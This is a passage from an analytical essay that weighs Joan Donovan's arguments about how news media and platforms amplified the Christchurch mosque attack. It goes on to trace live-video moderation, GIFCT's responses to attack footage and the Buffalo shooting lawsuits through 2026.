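The research on imitation mostly concerns mass killings in general, and its results conflict. Sherry Towers of Arizona State University led a 2015 study that found "significant evidence" that high-profile mass killings with firearms provoke others soon afterwards. According to Nieman Reports, later research led by the criminologist Adam Lankford found no such short-term effect, though the researchers accepted that some killers may have imitated others over a longer period. Even if killings cluster in time, that alone can't show whether the killer's name, his picture or simply the news of the deaths was responsible.

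The case for using the name sparingly therefore rests largely on what killers have said and done. The Parkland school gunman said that people would know who he was when they saw him on the news, and the Sandy Hook gunman kept a spreadsheet of earlier killers and their body counts. Using a name less does little harm after the first day or so. Kyle Clark, a Denver news anchor who plays down killers' names, still broadcasts them at first because viewers may have information for the police.

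None of this shows that quoting a killer's ideas leads to more killing. The evidence on ideas is about recruitment and curiosity: the Klan form, the American Nazi Party's membership and the searches for "incel". Hermansson reports that anti-Muslim hate crime in Britain rose by 593 per cent in the week after Christchurch, but news of the attack itself could have caused the rise, and Donovan never asked anyone to withhold that news.

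Reporting on killers can also prevent harm. Journalists investigating the man who shot worshippers in Sutherland Springs, Texas, in 2017 found that the Air Force had failed to report a conviction that should have stopped him buying guns. To find this, they needed his name and record, but not his opinions. The Unabomber is a harder case for Donovan's advice, because newspapers published his manifesto and his brother recognised the writing and helped to catch him. But the Unabomber was still at large when the manifesto was published, whereas the Christchurch attacker was already in custody when most reporters first heard of him.

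## What did Donovan hold the platforms responsible for, and does the argument stand?

On the day of the attack, Donovan also advised reporters to press Facebook to answer for "allowing islamophobic and murderous content", and ended her post, "The platform is the story." Columbia Journalism Review reprinted it. She was suggesting what to investigate, and she wrote the post before Facebook had explained how it handled the video. She gave her reasons in interviews over the next few months. Those reasons support the view that platforms share responsibility for what spreads on them, but they don't show that any platform caused the attack.

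### The argument

Her case rests on four claims:

1. Platforms already choose what to show and what to remove. Donovan told On the Media that taking the video down was "a choice that Facebook made". Twitter, she pointed out, left up some posts that broke its rules because it considered them newsworthy.
2. Platforms' revenue rewards extreme content. She said in the same interview that the business model gives people a reason to do something horrific on a livestream.
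3. Self-publishing moves the burden of amplification from editors to platforms. The attacker distributed his own material, she told PBS News Hour, so the companies now faced decisions that editors used to make.
4. Whoever supplies the broadcast tools shares the blame. Naughton (2019), in *Quote of the Day*, has her saying that companies which provide tools for sharing hateful ideologies will "share the blame for normalizing them".

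The blame in that last quotation is for making an ideology seem normal, a much smaller charge than blame for 51 deaths. Donovan also thought editors still bore some of the burden. She told On the Media that search results change within weeks, while news articles survive as the record of what happened.

### Her remedies and the Christchurch Call

In March 2019 Donovan said that platform companies had no code of ethics for amplification and would now have to develop one. This was the platforms' half of what she and boyd came to call strategic amplification. In May she told Columbia Journalism Review that companies should also remove accounts that harass people or use hate speech to silence them. She said some YouTube personalities used hate speech to attract viewers and ask for donations, and could not have grown so popular "without the platform's consent".

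That interview came out six days after the Christchurch Call, a voluntary pledge to eliminate terrorist and violent extremist content online. New Zealand's prime minister, Jacinda Ardern, and France's president, Emmanuel Macron, had launched it in Paris, and Google, Facebook and Twitter had signed it. Donovan objected that "there are no benchmarks to track progress, no data trails to audit." She also complained that the pledge ignored how hate groups raise money online and how easily they get payment services.

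She was a little harsh, because the Call's text does ask companies to report publicly and measurably on what they remove, and to review algorithms that might steer users towards such content. But it sets no targets or deadlines. In *Salvaging Flawed Discourses Surrounding NZ's 'Counter-Terrorism Legislation Bill'*, Veale (2021) supports her point about money, finding little in the Call's founding document about the online economies that help extremist groups grow.

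Removing accounts that harass people would probably not have stopped this attacker, who kept quiet and used new accounts. At most, it might have helped by shrinking the audiences of the people he watched and read.

### Choosing and failing to notice

The claim that platforms choose is the easiest to defend. In November 2026 a British inquiry heard that X, formerly Twitter, still let adults in Britain watch a video of the stabbing of a bishop. The man who murdered three girls at a dance class in Southport in 2024 had watched it shortly before the attack. An X executive said the clip did not break the company's rules, according to the BBC report *Violent video watched by Southport killer still on X* (Brahde, 2026). The retired judge who wrote the inquiry's first report accepted that X was acting lawfully, but called its refusal to remove the most graphic part "deeply regrettable".

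Other cases are less clear. In October 2026 TikTok removed 37 videos, some of which recreated mass shootings in a video game, after campaigners reported them. GPAHE, one of the groups that complained, describes this in *Following Intervention, TikTok Removes 37 Videos Linked to White Supremacist Attacks* (2026). TikTok already banned the promotion of violent extremism, so it had apparently failed to enforce a rule rather than chosen to keep the videos.

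With the word "allowing", Donovan blurs the difference between knowingly letting the Christchurch broadcast run and deciding how the platform works. Nobody at Facebook knew about the broadcast, so the company did not decide to let it run. But it chose to offer live video to ordinary users and chose which reports its staff would see first, and it can fairly be asked to defend those choices.

### Revenue and design

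The evidence on revenue is thinner. CBS News' *Hundreds of Instagram accounts push graphic real-life violence to millions* found people making thousands from posting such material. This fits Donovan's remark that some people who re-uploaded the Christchurch video wanted clicks and money. But it doesn't show that platforms earn more overall by carrying violence, which can also drive away advertisers and users. Facebook can hardly have earned much from a broadcast with fewer than 200 live views, and there is no sign that the attacker wanted money. Her claim is stronger if it is about attention, because a product built to hold people's attention is useful to anyone who wants an audience.

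That makes it a claim about design. The journalist Casey Newton suggested a way to test such claims in The Verge's *How Social Networks are Recruiting Teenage Extremists*. Newton distinguished internet problems, which come from having an open network that connects most of the world, from platform problems, which come from the features of a particular product. Opponents of vaccination can find one another online, which is an internet problem, but Facebook also recommended their groups to new mothers, which is a platform problem.

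Much of what happened on 15 March was a problem with the internet as a whole. Without Facebook, the attacker could still have posted on 8chan and put his document on file-sharing sites, and sympathisers could still have shared a video. Other parts were due to the platforms' design. *Social Media Are a Mass Shooter's Best Friend*, an Atlantic essay, describes how the video started playing automatically in Twitter's search results while its writer was looking for news. Twitter could have turned off autoplay for searches about the attack, much as YouTube turned off some of its search functions. Bromell adds that algorithms may at first have recommended the livestream as trending content.

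The attacker told New Zealand's Royal Commission of Inquiry that before the attack, YouTube had been a far more important source of information and inspiration for him than extreme right-wing sites, and the commission thought the other evidence was consistent with this. The commission also found that he had taken part in far-right Facebook groups and had donated to far-right groups and commentators abroad, which supports Donovan's interest in funding.

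The commission did not establish whether YouTube recommended the videos to the attacker or he went looking for them. Under Newton's distinction, the product would be at fault if it recommended them, but mostly not if he went looking for them. The attacker's own account may also be unreliable, because he seems to have played down his use of message boards.

### Were the companies wrongly blamed?

The technology blog Techdirt blamed the attacker and the people who cheered him on, and compared faulting the platforms with blaming radio for Hitler. Its article, *If You Think Big Internet Companies Are Somehow To Blame*, was a reply to journalists at the Washington Post and the Guardian rather than to Donovan, but most of it applies to her too.

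Techdirt's better argument was that no company could edit posts on Facebook's scale as a newspaper edits its pages. By one count it cites, Facebook users posted 293,000 status updates a minute, or about 422 million a day. An edited clip may be a news report or evidence of a crime, so somebody has to look at it before deleting it. Techdirt also warned against acting on threatening posts too readily. It said police in Wilmington, Delaware, had locked up black and brown teenagers who were only posing with guns or money on Instagram.

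Techdirt quotes Alex Stamos, Facebook's former chief security officer, at length. He argued that millions of people were looking for the video because they had heard on the news that it was too dangerous for them to see, and that tens of thousands of others were willing to supply it. He said the big companies' power to stop this was "less than you think".

*Algorithms won't stop the spread of live-streamed terror* (2019), published by the Australian security policy site The Strategist, also argued that software could not stop determined uploaders. Google deleted hundreds of YouTube accounts that users opened after the attack to share the footage or express sympathy with the attacker. The article put "the lion's share of the blame" on users like these.

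Techdirt was right about that, but Donovan had spoken of sharing the blame, and a platform with a smaller share is still partly responsible. The radio comparison is also weaker than Techdirt supposed. A radio station decides who goes on air, and if it gave a live microphone to anyone who asked, people would reasonably want to know what precautions it took.

Techdirt's argument about scale works well against the claim that Facebook could simply have deleted every copy, but poorly against complaints about product design. Techdirt itself agreed that how platforms promote content was worth discussing. Some of Facebook's failures had little to do with scale. For example, the company could change its rule on which user reports to prioritize without inventing new software. Removing only some copies can also do good, because people are less likely to come across a video by accident when it is harder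 to find.

### Cloudflare and 8chan

After the El Paso attack in August 2019, Cloudflare dropped 8chan as a customer. The company had protected the site from denial-of-service attacks, which knock a site offline by flooding it with traffic, and 8chan soon went down. Donovan told Hart (2019), in *Did 8chan Radicalize Mass Shooters?*, that nobody would want to rely on "a corporate denial of service" to stop what she considered terrorism, but that only corporations were in a position to act. She also thought it unclear whether 8chan radicalised people, though she said its users did draw in newcomers.

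Her unease was justified. Cloudflare had not recommended 8chan to anyone, and no court or regulator had told it to act. Bromell describes how New Zealand's largest telecommunications companies blocked sites that carried the Christchurch video until the sites removed it. Those companies also acted on their own at first, but the government's classification office banned the video within three days. Cloudflare's decision had no similar official backing, and 8chan returned under a new name that November.

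The published principles Donovan wanted would make such decisions more predictable. But a private company would still be in charge unless someone outside it could hear appeals, and she didn't say who that should be.

### Live video since Christchurch

"It isn't going to get a lot better than this," Stamos wrote on the day of the attack. In some ways it did.

In May 2019, just before the Paris summit, Facebook began suspending users from live video for a set period, such as 30 days, after a single violation of its most serious policies. This would probably not have stopped the Christchurch attacker. He posted links to his document on Facebook seven minutes before he went live, so unless he had already broken a rule, the company would have had to find and judge that post before the stream began.

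Cooperation between companies improved more. Bromell writes that the Global Internet Forum to Counter Terrorism (GIFCT), which runs the shared database of hashes, agreed in September 2019 to become an independent body with outside advisers, though industry still leads its board. GIFCT also set up a procedure for alerting members whenever an attacker's footage begins to circulate.

On 14 May 2022 a gunman killed ten Black people at a supermarket in Buffalo, New York, and streamed the attack on Twitch, Amazon's live video service. SPLC says his writings show that the Christchurch attacker inspired both his beliefs and his methods. Twitch cut off the stream less than two minutes after the shooting began, whereas Facebook never cut off the Christchurch stream. But viewers saved the Buffalo footage, and copies spread to other services.

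In *The Buffalo Attack Implications for Online Safety*, Ofcom, Britain's communications regulator, credited the Christchurch Call, GIFCT and similar schemes with a "notable impact" in reducing the spread of such footage since 2019, but warned that they work less well when smaller and newer services stay out. The Call therefore seems to have achieved more than Donovan expected, although its own contribution is hard to isolate because Ofcom judged several schemes together.

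Attackers have kept producing footage. GIFCT's *Incident Response Activity* lists 12 uses of its procedures for attackers' footage between Christchurch and August 2025, and 10 uses of the replacement procedures in 2026, up to mid-November. The real rise may be smaller than the rise in these counts, because the forum redrew its categories in September 2025 and has widened its scope over the years.

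The most serious test for Donovan's argument in 2026 was the May attack on the San Diego mosque, in which two teenagers killed three men and then themselves. Their writings left little doubt that the Christchurch attacker was their chief model, according to the Daily Mining Gazette (2026). CBS News found that they were on a private video call before and during the attack and that at least three people watched. One viewer urged another to alert the police, but it is unclear whether anyone did. Neither Facebook's rule nor Twitch's quick reaction would have helped, because there was no public broadcast to restrict or cut off.

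A recording got out anyway. GIFCT began its formal response the next day, and its members added about 110 visually distinct items to the database in under two days (GIFCT, 2026). After an attack in Bistrița, Romania, that October, they added three in just over a day (GIFCT, *Incident Response*, 2026). Outsiders can't work out from these counts how many copies got through or how many people watched them. An audit of the kind Donovan wanted would need both figures.

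The scheme also has a gap, because GIFCT's procedure covers only terrorism and violent extremism. It probably did not apply to another livestreamed attempted shooting, whose gunman had no clear ideology, although the footage would look much the same to a viewer. ISD, a research group that studies extremism, found 30 full copies of the livestream on X, with more than 8.9 million views between them.

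Despite all of this, the Counter Extremism Project found people on a message board still sharing links to the Christchurch video in mid-2026. Bromell argues that governments could eliminate such material only through drastic censorship, but that this is no excuse for doing nothing.

### The Buffalo families in court

Survivors of the Buffalo attack and relatives of the dead made an argument much like Donovan's in court. According to the Knight Institute's *Patterson v. Meta Platforms, Inc* (2026), they alleged that platforms had radicalised the gunman by recommending racist and violent content to him. Section 230, an American law of 1996, generally protects platforms from liability for what their users post. The plaintiffs therefore sued over the products, which they said the companies had designed to be addictive.

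A county judge let the cases go ahead in 2024. An appeals court reversed that decision by three votes to two in July 2025, holding that Section 230 and the First Amendment protected the companies (Insurance Journal, 2025). Peltz (2026) reported in *Social media firms not liable for the 2022 Buffalo mass shooting* that New York's highest court also ruled for the companies, by four votes to three, on 23 November 2026.

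The judges in the majority held that the gunman's actions were too extraordinary to be a foreseeable result of how Meta, Alphabet and Reddit had designed their products, and did not rely on Section 230 for those companies. The claims against Twitch, Discord and 4chan failed under Section 230 because the families had not specified what was addictive about those services.

New York's highest court ruled for the companies by four votes to three, but Goldman (2026), in *NY's Highest Court Says Social Media Services Aren't Liable for Buffalo Shooting*, describes the split as three, one and three. Judge Caitlin Halligan, the fourth vote in the majority, agreed with the three dissenters that the families had properly alleged addictive design. She still ruled for the companies because the design had allegedly harmed the gunman, who then planned the killings in detail himself, and because she knew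 of no court that had held provocative content responsible for a violent crime. The majority limited its ruling to cases like this one, so people who say a platform's design harmed them directly can still sue.

Techdirt's article *NY Appeals Court* called the lawsuits scapegoating and said there was "zero evidence" linking the platforms to the attack. That overstates what the courts decided. They ruled on whether the complaints could proceed, so no court tested the evidence.

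The ruling doesn't refute Donovan's own claim, since a company can help to normalise an ideology without foreseeably causing a particular massacre. But Halligan also worried that liability would "sweep broadly" if a correlation between using a platform and committing violence were enough to establish it. The idea that whoever supplies the tools shares the blame is also too broad, because taken literally it would include the maker of the attacker's phone. Donovan needs to add that the supplier could reasonably have acted differently, as Facebook could have in handling reports and Twitter could have with a video that played automatically.
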